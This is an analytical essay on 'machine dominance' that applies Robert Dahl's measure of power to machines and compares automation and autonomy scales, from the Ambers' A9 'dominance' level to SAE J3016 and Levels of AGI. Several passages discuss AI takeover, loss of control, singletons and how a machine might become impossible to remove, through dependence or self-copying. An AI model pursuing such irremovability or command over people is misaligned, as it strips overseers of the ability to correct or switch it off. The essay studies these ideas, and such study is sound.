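# Machine dominance: superintelligent machines that command other agents, and where they stand on scales of automation

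## What does it mean for a machine to dominate other agents?

Machine dominance means that a machine commands other agents who have no practical way to refuse its orders, get out of its reach or remove it. The idea comes up mostly in writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some scales of automation put machine dominance at their top level, above machines that only work alone.

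A machine dominates other agents when it decides what they do and they comply. Suppose a machine runs a ball-bearing factory where no person has been on the floor for a year. It schedules the lines, inspects the output and books its own repairs. The owners still decide whether to sell the plant, the steel mill still sets its own prices, and a nearby factory run by another machine still competes for the same customers. The first machine would dominate them if it also decided what the owners may do with the profits, what the mill rolls and for whom, and how many bearings the rival's machine makes, and they all went along. It could do so without being any better at making bearings than before.

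### Automation, autonomy, agents and superintelligence

Automation means having a machine do all or part of a task that a person did or would otherwise have to do. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, defines it slightly more narrowly, as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. The first definition also covers tasks that no person has ever done. Both definitions describe a relation between a machine and a task, so a machine can automate a great deal without giving orders to anyone.

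Autonomy is the degree to which a machine chooses and acts without human approval or intervention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as something developers decide separately from what the system can do. The paper gives the example of a program that runs calculations all day unsupervised but has no tool except a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy and little ability. Another program may have many tools but stop to ask its user before each step, which makes it capable but not very autonomous. The paper measures autonomy by how involved the "user" is, and the user may be another AI system. A program closely supervised by a second program would therefore rank low. But if no human had looked at either program in months, the pair would be highly autonomous when measured by human involvement.

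Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed AI research in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. Both definitions describe software products, which is too narrow for a discussion of who commands whom. In the broad sense, an agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals. The theory of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) needs a similarly broad definition, which covers any "biological, cyber-physical or social actor" that can set goals. The "other agents" a machine might dominate therefore include people, other machines, and institutions such as companies, courts and governments.

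In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human beings at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition covers ability, presumably including persuasion and strategy as well as mathematics. It does not specify what the intellect owns, whom it can reach or whether anybody obeys it. A superintelligence that only answered exam questions in a sealed room would meet the definition without commanding anyone. A machine of ordinary ability might still command a small group of people if they depended on it enough.

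### Power

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and saying to himself that he commands all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A policeman at a junction does have power when he sends traffic left and most of it would have gone straight on.

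Dahl turned the idea into a small piece of arithmetic. Let *p₁* be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A performs some act, and *p₂* the probability that B responds in that way if A does not perform it. The amount of A's power over B, for that act and that response, is

*M* = *p₁* − *p₂*

One of Dahl's students, Jones, has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so *M* is 0.98. For the man on the street corner, both probabilities are the same, so *M* is zero, however perfect the obedience looks. *M* would also be zero for a machine that "ordered" people to do what they were about to do anyway, so compliance alone is poor evidence of power.

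Dahl points out that the measure does not refer to what A intends. This is convenient with machines, because we can ask how much power a machine has without first settling whether it wants anything.

An agent commands others, in the sense that matters for dominance, when it directs what they do, whether through granted authority or some other means of getting compliance. It need not hold the highest job title. Dahl describes a corporation whose top officials comply at once whenever the president announces a new policy. An investigator then discovers that the head of sales had proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand. If the head of sales were a machine, the human president would be approving whatever the software proposed.

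Dahl thinks that saying A has power over B is not very informative without the *base* of the power (the resources A can draw on), the *means* by which A uses them, the *scope* (which of B's actions it affects) and the *amount*. He also doubts that these combine into one overall score. For example, he can get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town, and the local police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thinks we can't say which of them has more power unless we treat the two relationships as comparable. Anyone who claims that a machine is powerful should likewise specify whom it has power over and in what matters.

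Dahl limited his definition to relations among people, whether individuals, groups, offices, governments or states, so applying it to machines extends it. This causes little trouble when A is a machine, because the calculation needs only an act, a response and a comparison, but it can go wrong when B is one. Some software does nothing until another program calls it, and then does exactly what the call specifies. *M* is then at its maximum, but only because the software would otherwise have done nothing, and calling this power is like saying that someone has power over a light switch. The rival's machine in the bearing factory is a better case, because it has its own production targets and something has to turn it away from them.

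### From power to dominance

Dahl's power over Jones was nearly total, as far as that one book went, and yet he hardly dominated him. Jones could have dropped the course, and the university could have dismissed Dahl. Dominance takes more than power. A machine dominates other agents when

1. it directs what they do,
2. they cannot effectively refuse or leave, and
3. nobody can remove it.

The word "effectively" matters because an agent may be formally allowed to refuse even when refusing is useless in practice. An agent can effectively refuse if it can say no and bear the consequences.

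The machine that runs the bearing factory alone fails the test because it directs nobody. Some real machines do direct others. Andon Labs, a company that hands small businesses over to AI agents, runs shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) reported that a lead agent there acts as a kind of chief executive over sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. When one café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made the offers. At another of the company's businesses, an agent called Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. These agents command people in a quite literal sense, since people do things at work because a machine has told them to.

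The machine lacks any hold over those people. A barista who dislikes its orders can presumably quit, as she could in any café, and Andon Labs has built in protections for the workers. Luna's authority is also limited. When, after months of warnings and extra training, it recommended that the shop part ways with an employee, humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out themselves.

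In a hypothetical dry valley, a water authority puts a machine in charge of irrigation. The farmers have no other source of water and cannot move their fields. If the machine tells a farmer to grow barley instead of almonds, she grows barley, because she has no effective way to refuse or leave. But the machine's power over the farmers depends on the authority's board, which meets every month and can replace the machine by a simple vote and go back to opening the sluices by hand.

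Twenty years later, nobody in the valley remembers how to work the sluices, only the machine can control the pumps, and switching it off for a week would ruin everyone's harvest. The board still has its legal right to vote, but neither it nor anyone outside the valley can now use that right without causing more harm than the valley could bear. All three conditions therefore hold, and the machine dominates the farmers, even if it has become no more intelligent and done nothing hostile.

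Being impossible to remove would not make a machine dominant unless it also met the other conditions. A program that had copied itself onto so many computers that nobody could delete it would still command no one if everyone ignored its instructions.

Some cases are borderline, such as when no single farmer can get rid of the machine but all of them together could. If they are able to organise, they can remove it, and the last condition fails. If each farmer would lose her water the moment she tried to contact the others, their combined power is of little use to them. The test does not draw a sharp line between these situations, and it probably should not.

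Dominance, like power, also has a scope. The irrigation machine dominates the valley's farmers in what they plant, but it has no control over whom they marry or over the next valley. Calling the machine dominant doesn't imply that its dominance is good or bad, and it may distribute the water more fairly than the board did. Republican political theorists use "domination" to mean subjection to a power one cannot hold to account. They hold that such subjection is objectionable even if nobody ever misuses the power, which is a moral claim that needs its own argument.

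### What dominance is not

People often use "AI dominance" to mean a company's market position. One firm may sell most of the world's AI models and leave its customers with hardly any choice of supplier. But the people who run the firm set the terms, and they can withdraw or replace a model. In Dahl's terms, the model is part of the base of the firm's power, along with its patents and cash.

A state that gains a military lead through AI can dominate others without the machine itself being dominant. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) considers a state, an elite group or an individual that obtains a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or to appropriate enormous resources. The victims may well live under dominance, but the state, group or individual dominates them. For the machine to be the dominant party, its nominal masters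 would have to lose the ability to overrule it or replace it.

Games can also cause confusion, because a program that wins at chess has some power in Dahl's sense. By attacking the king, it gets its opponent to make moves she would not otherwise have made. But this power is limited to the game, and she can resign whenever she likes. A commentator who writes that the program "dominated" her means that it played much better.

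Finally, a machine may do most of a task, but its share of the work does not determine whether it dominates other agents. The lone factory machine does all the work and directs nobody. The AI managers at Andon Labs hire people because there is physical work they cannot do themselves. A machine could in principle do almost none of the work in an economy and command everyone who does it.

### Takeover, loss of control and the singleton

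*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes a takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. A takeover is an event that can bring about the condition of dominance, but it does not have to. In Chin and colleagues' summary, only one of the mechanisms Bales distinguishes involves AI systems actively exercising power over humans, while another merely undermines people's power to get what they want.

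The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a system may command nobody, even if it is impossible to remove. Chin and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, to mean that people lose the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that AI could cause this through disruption alone, without gaining control itself.

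Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A machine that dominated every other agent on Earth would be a singleton, at least if no independent power lay within reach in space. But a democratic world republic with no machine in charge could also be a singleton, and the irrigation machine dominates its valley while being far from one.

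## Which scale of automation has machine dominance as its top level?

Machine dominance appears to be the top level of the scale that George and Paul Amber published in *Anatomy of Automation* in 1962, although some later writers date the book to 1964. The Ambers ranked machines by the human abilities they take over, starting with muscle power. In the usual account of their scale, the second-highest level is creativity and the highest is "dominance," where a machine commands others.

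The Ambers wrote about factory equipment when there was no agreed definition of automation. Popular writers used the word for almost any machine that saved labour, including the mechanical cotton picker and the forklift. Several engineers and management scholars responded by ranking machines instead of arguing over the definition.

### Bright's 17 levels of mechanisation

James Bright of the Harvard Business School published one of these rankings in *Automation and Management* (1958). Encyclopedia.com's article on automation credits him with the most careful attempt to define the word, and reports that he gave up and divided production technology into 17 levels of sophistication. Samothrakis (2018), in *Viewpoint*, a short paper on AI and labour, gives a modernised list of the levels. He worked from a quotation of Bright in a later book, so the phrasing may not be Bright's. A condensed version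 looks like this:

| Levels | What the equipment does |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Bare hand, hand tool, powered hand tool, power tool under hand control |
| 5–8 | Repeats one fixed action, runs through a fixed sequence, works by remote control, starts when material arrives |
| 9–11 | Measures the work, signals when a measurement reaches a preset value, records performance |
| 12–14 | Changes speed or position according to a measurement, rejects bad pieces, selects a suitable set of actions |
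| 15–17 | Corrects itself after operating, corrects itself while operating, anticipates what is needed and adjusts |

A machine that grinds steel balls for bearings could be at almost any level on this list without giving orders to other agents. At level 9 it measures each ball, and at level 10 it also signals when one is too large. At level 13 it rejects the bad ball. At level 15 it resets the grinding wheel afterwards. At level 17 it needs no help with the balls, and it anticipates wear on the wheel and moves the wheel before any ball comes out wrong.

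Samothrakis connects anticipation with Aristotle's claim that humanity would always need slaves unless machines could anticipate their masters' desires. On that reading, a machine at the top level of Bright's scale would be something like a perfect servant.

Bright's levels describe pieces of equipment, and a factory usually contains equipment at several levels. The Encyclopedia.com article mentions a seamless-pipe mill that one writer in the 1950s treated as an example of the automatic factory. The mill combined analog, pneumatic and mechanical devices to move the steel faster, and it cut the crew from 20 men to 9 while increasing output four times. We could assign each device a level, but none of Bright's levels describes the relation between the equipment and the nine men who stayed.

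### The Ambers' scale

The Ambers' scale may be older than Bright's book. Amber and Amber (1957) addressed automotive engineers in *A Yardstick for Automation* a year before Bright's book came out, and the paper's title suggests an early version of the scale. In its usual form the scale has ten levels, A0 to A9, each with a human attribute that the machine now supplies. The illustrations in this table come from an imaginary bearing factory, not from the Ambers.

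| Level | Human attribute | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | None | A hand file |
| A1 | Energy | An electric drill |
| A2 | Dexterity | A press that fits one bearing ring each time a worker loads it |
| A3 | Diligence | A press that loads itself and repeats the cycle all night |
| A4 | Judgment | A grinder that measures each ball and adjusts its wheel |
| A5 | Evaluation | A computer that weighs several measurements and sets the speed of the line |
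| A6 | Learning | A controller that improves part of its own program with experience |
| A7 | Reasoning | A system that traces a run of bad balls back to its cause |
| A8 | Creativity | A system that designs a new kind of bearing |
| A9 | Dominance | A machine that commands others |

The attribute names follow the usual account of the scale and may not match the exact wording of the 1962 book. The wording matters most in the top row, where a word such as "leadership" or "supervision" instead of "dominance" would describe a machine much closer to a foreman.

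Each step up the scale hands one more human attribute to the machine. The worker with an electric drill no longer supplies the force, but she still has to aim and know when to stop. By A4 she doesn't have to check the balls. By A8 the factory doesn't need its design engineers, and about the only thing left for people is to decide what the factory should do and tell everybody else to do it. Dominance may come last on the scale because giving orders seemed to be the last thing left to hand over. (Most later scales use a different principle. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, for example, rank how far a computer decides and acts without asking a person.)

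Factory owners could buy very little that matched the upper levels. The Encyclopedia.com article reports that in the mid-1960s few production processes ran without human interference from raw material to finished product, and that scheduling an oil refinery by computer was still experimental. But fears of machine rule were fairly common. Samuel Butler imagined machines dominating people in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and in 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people might not know when to turn off a fast machine until it was too late.

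The Ambers may have had such warnings in mind. But the dominance row, as people usually report it, consists of an attribute and a brief description, with no explanation of how the machine comes to command anyone or why they would obey. Even if a machine could reach A8, we have no reason yet to think that A9 comes next.

### Is command an attribute like dexterity or judgment?

Suppose we move the machines from the bearing factory to an uninhabited island with a power supply and plenty of steel. The drill still drills, the grinder still judges the balls, and the design system still comes up with new bearings. But the machine from the top row now commands nobody, even though nothing inside it has changed, because command, unlike dexterity or judgment, requires somebody else to comply.

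Creativity also depends on other people, since a bearing design is original only if nobody has thought of it before. The system on the island might therefore turn out to be less creative than it looked once we compare its designs with everyone else's. But that comparison doesn't require the other designers to respond to the system, whereas command does require a response from another agent. Without a B, there is nothing for Dahl's measure of power to compare.

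A better reply is that the Ambers meant a trait. We call some people dominant because of how they behave, whether or not they currently have anyone under them. Diligence is also a character trait, and though it is a little strange to apply it to a press, we call a press diligent because it does what a diligent worker would do. In the same way, we could call a machine dominant because it is good at choosing orders, wording them and getting its way, even when it has no one to command.

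However, a talent for command is much less than dominance, since a gifted general without an army controls nothing. If the top level describes a talent, it fits with the rest of the scale, but a machine could reach it without dominating anyone. The level could instead describe actual command over others, but we can't build that into a machine the way we build in a measuring device.

People can hand over some of the *work* of commanding to machines. According to the Encyclopedia.com article, the foreman's job was under threat in the 1960s because computers increasingly did the scheduling, which had been an important prerogative of foremen. Suppose a foreman used to tell a worker to be at the fourth press by nine, and a computer now prints the same instruction. This is automation in the ordinary sense, because a machine has taken over a person's task. But the worker presumably still turns up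 because the company pays her and could fire her. The computer's authority comes from the company, which can withdraw it and go back to a foreman, and the worker can still quit.

Whether a machine "commands others" also depends a lot on who the others are. Modern electrical substation equipment can monitor and control thousands of devices across a power network. If those devices count as "others", the equipment already belongs on the top level, although it commands them only as a person commands a light switch.

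Placing dominance at the top of the scale is also hard to defend. A traffic light on a fixed timer repeats its cycle diligently, which puts it at about A3. It doesn't measure or reason, yet it gets thousands of drivers a day to stop when they would otherwise have driven on. It doesn't dominate them, since the city can take it down, but it directs them from near the bottom of the scale. So a machine can direct people without learning, reasoning or creativity, and a machine that has all three, such as one that invents new bearings, may direct nobody.

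Engineers sometimes compare graded scales of automation with the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. The Mohs scale uses a simple test, since a harder mineral scratches a softer one. There is no obvious similar test for ranking creativity above reasoning, or dominance above creativity.

Frohm, Lindström and colleagues, in *Levels of Automation in Manufacturing*, propose replacing the single scale of automation with two, a seven-step scale for physical and mechanical automation and a second one for cognitive and information-related automation. Separate scales help classify machines that think well but do no physical work, though they don't obviously help classify machines that command. In a warehouse, for example, a terminal might tell a worker with a handcart which shelf to visit next. The terminal does none of the lifting and only a modest amount of thinking, but the worker follows its instructions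 all day.

*Viewpoint* and the Ambers' scale also share an assumption with older lists of what people and machines each do best. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a case study in information extraction, criticises treating automation as a "substitution problem", in which the workflow is fixed and machines replace people at selected tasks. According to the paper, this leads engineers to compare people with machines when they could be designing work in which the two intertwine. The criticism applies especially to the top level. Substitution describes a machine that replaces a human grinder fairly well, because the job stays the same. A machine that commands the factory decides which jobs exist, who does them and what the factory makes, so it changes the workflow itself rather than just taking over one of the old jobs.

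### Nof's revision and the "automation singularity"

Shimon Nof, an industrial engineer at Purdue University, "updated and expanded" the Ambers' scale for the *Springer Handbook of Automation* (2009). His version appears to no longer include dominance. It seems to assign A9 to collaborative networks and A10 to A12 to creativity, compassion and humour. This fits his discussion of networked collaboration, which he places at "level A9 and higher". His examples include wikis, shared editing of design documents, and teams of software agents or robots that work in parallel.

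The revised scale gives machines that work with others the number that the Ambers apparently gave to a machine that commands others. Nof may just have been describing what machines were doing by 2009. The revised scale still contains attributes that a machine can't have on its own, because collaboration requires a partner and a joke arguably requires an audience. But collaboration, unlike command, doesn't require that the other party be unable to leave.

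The scale ranks machines by the human ability they represent, which also fits poorly with Nof's own view of automation. In his survey of 331 people, most of them students, the most common definition of automation, given by 27%, was that it replaces human work. Nof calls this partly wrong, because a lot of automation does things people could never do, such as guiding missiles or manufacturing microelectronics. If he is right, a scale based on human abilities has no obvious place for some of the most important machines.

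Nof discusses machine rule separately, in a passage on risk. After listing large failures such as blackouts and breakdowns in air traffic control, he raises what he calls the automation singularity, asking whether machines that are too autonomous, and that can collaborate to improve and sustain themselves, would eventually exceed human intelligence. Such machines might make discoveries too complex for people to understand, or act in ways that seem out of control and even aim at "overpowering people". The idea resembles the intelligence explosion, in which machines that design better machines soon far surpass human ability.

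Nof gives very little argument for this warning. It takes up about a paragraph, much of it questions, and ends by comparing the challenge to the rule against playing with fire. He doesn't say which level of his scale such machines would occupy, or explain how making incomprehensible discoveries would give a machine power over anyone. Earlier in the same chapter, he counts it among the advantages of artificial intelligence that people can restrain or even delete it when necessary. A machine could dominate people only if they lost that ability, and he doesn't explain in the warning how they would lose it.

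The new 2023 edition of the handbook still cites the Ambers' book and discusses the risks of automation. The survey now includes 506 respondents.

### Why the degree of automation stops at 1

Nof also describes the degree of automation, which is the number of automated operations divided by the total number of operations required. It is 0 for a fully manual system and 1 for a fully automatic one.

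His example is a bioreactor, a vessel for growing cells or microbes. The equipment makes seven decisions automatically, and a laboratory supervisor makes the other five. A simple count gives

7 / (7 + 5) ≈ 0.58

Nof says that this isn't good enough, because the decisions are not alike. Opening a valve when the temperature reaches a limit is much easier than working out why a culture is dying. He therefore weights each decision by its complexity, which engineers usually assess by the number of steps in a control program. If *wᵢ* is the weight of decision *i*, and *aᵢ* is 1 when the machine makes the decision and 0 when a person does, the degree of automation is

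*D* = Σ *wᵢaᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

The weights can change *D* a great deal. Suppose, with invented weights, that each of the seven automated decisions takes 20 steps and each of the supervisor's five would take 60. Then *D* = 140 / 440, or about 0.32. If we swap the weights, so that the same seven automated decisions are now the hard ones, *D* = 420 / 520, or about 0.81.

The degree of automation also depends on which tasks we count. Nof points out that a document system with an automatic scanner has a degree of 1 if we count only scanning. If we also count feeding in the documents and recovering from failures, and people do those tasks, the degree falls below 1.

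Whatever the weights, *D* can't exceed 1, because everything in the numerator is also in the denominator. Suppose the bioreactor equipment takes over all twelve decisions, so that *D* = 12/12 = 1. It then starts telling the technicians when to come to work, which cultures to grow and which visitors to let in. *D* is still 1, whether we keep the original list of decisions or add the three new ones to get 15/15.

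The ratio can register some of this. If we had included those three decisions from the start, while the supervisor was still making them, *D* would have been 12/15, or 0.8, with equal weights, and would have risen to 1 when the machine took over. But the ratio counts a decision about a technician the same as a decision about a valve. The formula has no term for whether the technicians obey, whether they can quit, or whether anyone can switch the machine off, so a machine alone on an island and a machine that ruled a continent could both score 1.

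A dominant machine might score very low. Suppose it makes five decisions about what everyone in a town must produce, and the people make 95 decisions about how to produce it. If every decision has equal weight, the degree of automation is 0.05.

### Samothrakis's three extra levels

Samothrakis extends Bright's scale with three levels for machines that have "social mastery abilities". A machine at level 18 anticipates human needs and adapts to the social context. At level 19 it anticipates social needs, and at level 20 it creates social needs and fulfils them. He describes control at these levels as "game-theoretic" and "creative", presumably because the machine must consider how others will respond to it.

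A machine can gain power by creating needs, without issuing any orders. Suppose a machine makes booking doctors' appointments so convenient that clinics stop answering the telephone, and after a few years nobody can see a doctor without it. Because patients now need the machine, they give it personal details and accept appointment times that they would otherwise have refused. It therefore has power over them in Dahl's sense, and they can hardly opt out. As with the irrigation machine, whether it dominates them depends on whether anyone can still replace it.

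Samothrakis argues that people at the top of society use the labour and resources they control to reshape society as they wish, and that they are already "arguably playing the role of Level 1 machines". He evidently means the first *group* in his table, which contains levels 18 to 20. He counts marketing software as a low-level tool, since it can help test which advertisement sells more perfume, but a marketer decides to make people want the perfume.

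The comparison with elites makes the extended scale less convincing as a ranking of machine abilities. Samothrakis discusses elites under the heading "Money Power" and attributes most of their influence to the labour and resources they command. A rich family can reshape a city without anticipating needs any better than its employees do. A machine that took over the family's role would need its wealth or some other way to get people to cooperate, and the scale includes neither.

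Samothrakis hardly argues for the added levels. Apart from the brief remark about social mastery, they are three lines in a table, and he doesn't describe how a machine would get from level 17 to level 20. He mainly wants to show that automation will make people work longer hours. He also guesses in a footnote, without giving reasons, that machines with human-like qualities are at least a hundred years away.

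## Where do other scales of machine autonomy stop?

Most other scales of machine autonomy stop at a machine that works without people. At the top level, the computer needs no approval, the car needs no driver or the software needs no user, but the machine doesn't give orders to anybody. Two recent scales include directing others, but one measures teamwork and the other covers authority that an organisation lends to a machine. None of these scales has a level where the agents being directed cannot refuse, leave or remove the machine, so the Ambers' "dominance" has no real counterpart.

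The best-known scale comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Sheridan revised it with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). For cars, the usual scale is J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, and people in other fields have copied its numbering. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) adapts J3016 to computers that reason about law, and *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) adapts it to AI that prepares and analyses data.

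Several newer scales cover general-purpose AI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper most people call "Levels of AGI", grade systems by ability and by autonomy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role they leave to the user, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade each agent separately on several properties. Lassiter and Bent's survey reproduces a four-level scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Chojecki's scale, in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), is modelled on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they could use.

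Two more scales deal with what organisations let their agents do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale written for use at ExxonMobil, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) presents a system that adjusts an agent's authority while the agent works. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, describes AGI as high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, rather than as a level on a scale.

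| Scale | What it orders | Top level | The human's place there | Does the machine direct anyone else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | How much the computer decides and does by itself | 10: decides everything | Out of the decision | No |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | The same, for each of four functions | 10 on every function | Ignored | No |
| SAE J3016 | How much of the driving the system does, and where | 5: drives in all conditions | Passenger, or absent | No |
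| Morris and colleagues, performance | Ability compared with skilled adults | 5: outperforms everyone | Unspecified | No |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | How people and AI share a task | 5: "AI as an Agent" | Somebody to consult now and then | No |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 5: user as observer | Reads logs, holds an off-switch | Not because of its level, though an agent may be the user of other agents |
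| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | Independence from oversight | A.5: all tasks without oversight | None | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | Effect on the surroundings | E.5: comprehensive control of a physical environment | Unspecified | Possibly, but the definition doesn't require it |
| OECD | Human involvement in the system's actions | "Human-out-of-the-loop" | None | No |
| Eliot | Automation of legal reasoning | 6: superhuman | Unspecified | No |
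| *A Survey of Data Agents* | Who leads a data task | 5: full autonomy | Disengaged | No |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | How much the organisation allows | A5: "mind off" | Sets policies beforehand | No |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | What the agent could do | C5: "Plant Manager" | Unspecified | Only if we take the title literally |
| Chojecki | Ten abilities and the rate of self-improvement | AAI-4: full AGI | Possibly a member of the team | Yes, it orchestrates agents or people |
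| Shajari | How much authority the agent holds | A4: acts and delegates | Sets the ceiling on its authority | Yes, subordinates, within limits |
| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality and intelligence | High on all three | Unspecified | Not by definition |

### A computer that ignores the human

Suppose a farmer and a computer in the irrigation valley have to decide when to open a sluice. At level 1 of the 2000 scale, which Eliot reproduces, the computer gives her no help. At level 2 it offers her every possible opening time, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it opens the sluice if she approves. At level 6 it opens the sluice unless she objects within a set time, so if she is out in the fields, she agrees by default.

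From level 7 to level 9 the computer controls the sluice in the same way, and only what it tells the farmer changes. At level 7 it always tells her afterwards what it did, at level 8 it tells her only if she asks, and at level 9 it tells her only if it decides to. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores her.

Ignoring someone is different from commanding her. The computer may flood the farmer's barley, and she'll have to replant, but it hasn't directed her to do anything and doesn't depend on her compliance. In the wording usually quoted from 1978, level 10 was a little milder, since the computer did the whole job if it decided the job should be done, and told the human if it decided she should know.

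Equipment with almost no intelligence can reach level 10. For example, a sealed thermostat that nobody in the building can override decides everything about the heating and ignores the occupants. The level describes the relation between one person and one computer over one task, so it gives little information about how important the task is or who else it affects.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had noticed a different problem, that "the task" usually has several parts. They distinguished four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The valley's computer might collect the rainfall readings by itself and do nearly all of the forecasting, yet only suggest when to open the sluice and leave the farmer to pull the lever. They wanted designers to choose the levels by first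 asking how automation would affect people's workload, awareness and skills, and then how reliable it was and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

None of the four functions covers getting other agents to comply. If we counted an order as a way of carrying out an action, a computer that opens the sluice with a motor would get the same level as one that makes the farmer open it by threatening to cut off her water. That is reasonable for designing a control panel, since the sluice opens either way, but it doesn't distinguish automation from command.

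### Cars, surgeons and lawyers

At Level 2 of J3016 the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a user must be ready to take over when it issues a "request to intervene". At Level 4 no user has to be ready to take over, as long as the system stays within the conditions it was built for, such as certain streets or weather. At Level 5 the system is not limited to such conditions.

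The nearest thing to an order in this scale is therefore the request at Level 3. The system tells a person to do something, and the safety of the car may depend on her doing it. Level 5 has no such request because there is no driver to receive it. Even at Level 5, choosing the destination isn't part of the driving task, so a taxi would take its passenger to the airport if she asked.

Scales modelled on J3016 tend to define the job as narrowly as it does. Eliot cites one for medical robots, whose Level 5 is a robotic surgeon that can perform an entire operation. A human surgeon also tells the nurses what to hand her and decides with the anaesthetist when to stop. The definition of Level 5 leaves this out, so a robot could meet it whether it operated alone or directed a team.

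Eliot goes one level further than J3016. At his Level 5, a computer can reason about every area of law roughly as well as people can. At Level 6, it exceeds human intelligence. He calls this level "ill-defined" and includes it as a placeholder, for completeness, without claiming that anyone will ever build such a machine.

If a court let a machine decide cases, the machine's rulings would bind people because the court's bailiffs would enforce them. But that would already be true at Eliot's Level 4, where a machine works by itself in one area, such as bankruptcy law. Going from Level 4 to Level 6 makes the machine a much better lawyer but gives it no means of its own to enforce rulings.

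### Superhuman ability and full autonomy

Morris and colleagues rate ability and autonomy separately. Their performance levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of these adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system (called "Virtuoso" in earlier versions of the paper) the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman in one narrow domain, and a system that was superhuman across a wide range of mental tasks would be an artificial superintelligence.

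"Levels of AGI" describes six levels of autonomy, from no AI (Level 0) to AI as an agent (Level 5). In between, AI serves as a tool, consultant, collaborator or expert. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but designers still choose which level to use. A superintelligence could therefore serve as a tool at Level 1, where a person controls the task and gives the machine the dull parts.

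Level 4 comes closest to command. The AI drives the interaction, while the human gives guidance or performs some of the subtasks. If the AI also chose the subtasks, the human would, to a small extent, be working for it. At Level 5 the AI is fully autonomous and the definition no longer includes subtasks, much as the driver disappears from J3016. Morris and colleagues list "concentration of power" among the example risks of Level 5, but they don't specify there who would hold the power or how the machine's autonomy would produce it, so the phrase fits a company that owned a million obedient agents at least as well as a machine that ruled.

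Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role. She is an operator at Level 1, a collaborator at Level 2, a consultant at Level 3, an approver at Level 4 and an observer at Level 5. The agent contacts an approver when it is stuck, or when it needs a password or her consent to something consequential. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise change what the agent is doing. Level 5 is still not dominance, because a user with a working off-switch can remove the agent.

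The user can be another AI system, so a chatbot that passes a patient's question to a specialised medical agent becomes that agent's user. This allows for machines that direct other machines, but the scale rates an agent by how much its user directs it. It therefore can't rank machines by how much they direct others. Suppose a scheduling agent must get a human's approval for every plan, and then gives step-by-step instructions to 50 other agents. All 51 agents get a low level, and a reader couldn't tell from those levels that one agent directs the other 50.

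Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the ladder with a profile of an agent's autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The highest grade for goal complexity goes to an agent that can generate its own goals. They built profiles for the Go program AlphaGo, a Waymo car and two language models. They point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on the tools it has and where it operates.

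Efficacy, meaning an agent's causal effect on its surroundings, looks the most promising place to find command. They grade it by combining the size of the effect with the kind of environment. If we number constrained, intermediate and comprehensive effects 1 to 3, and simulated, mediated and physical environments 1 to 3, then their grid follows a simple rule:

*E* = effect + environment − 1

A system with comprehensive control over a physical environment gets the highest grade, 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. In a mediated environment, the agent can influence the physical world only through people, who must interpret its output and act on it. A system with comprehensive control there gets 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

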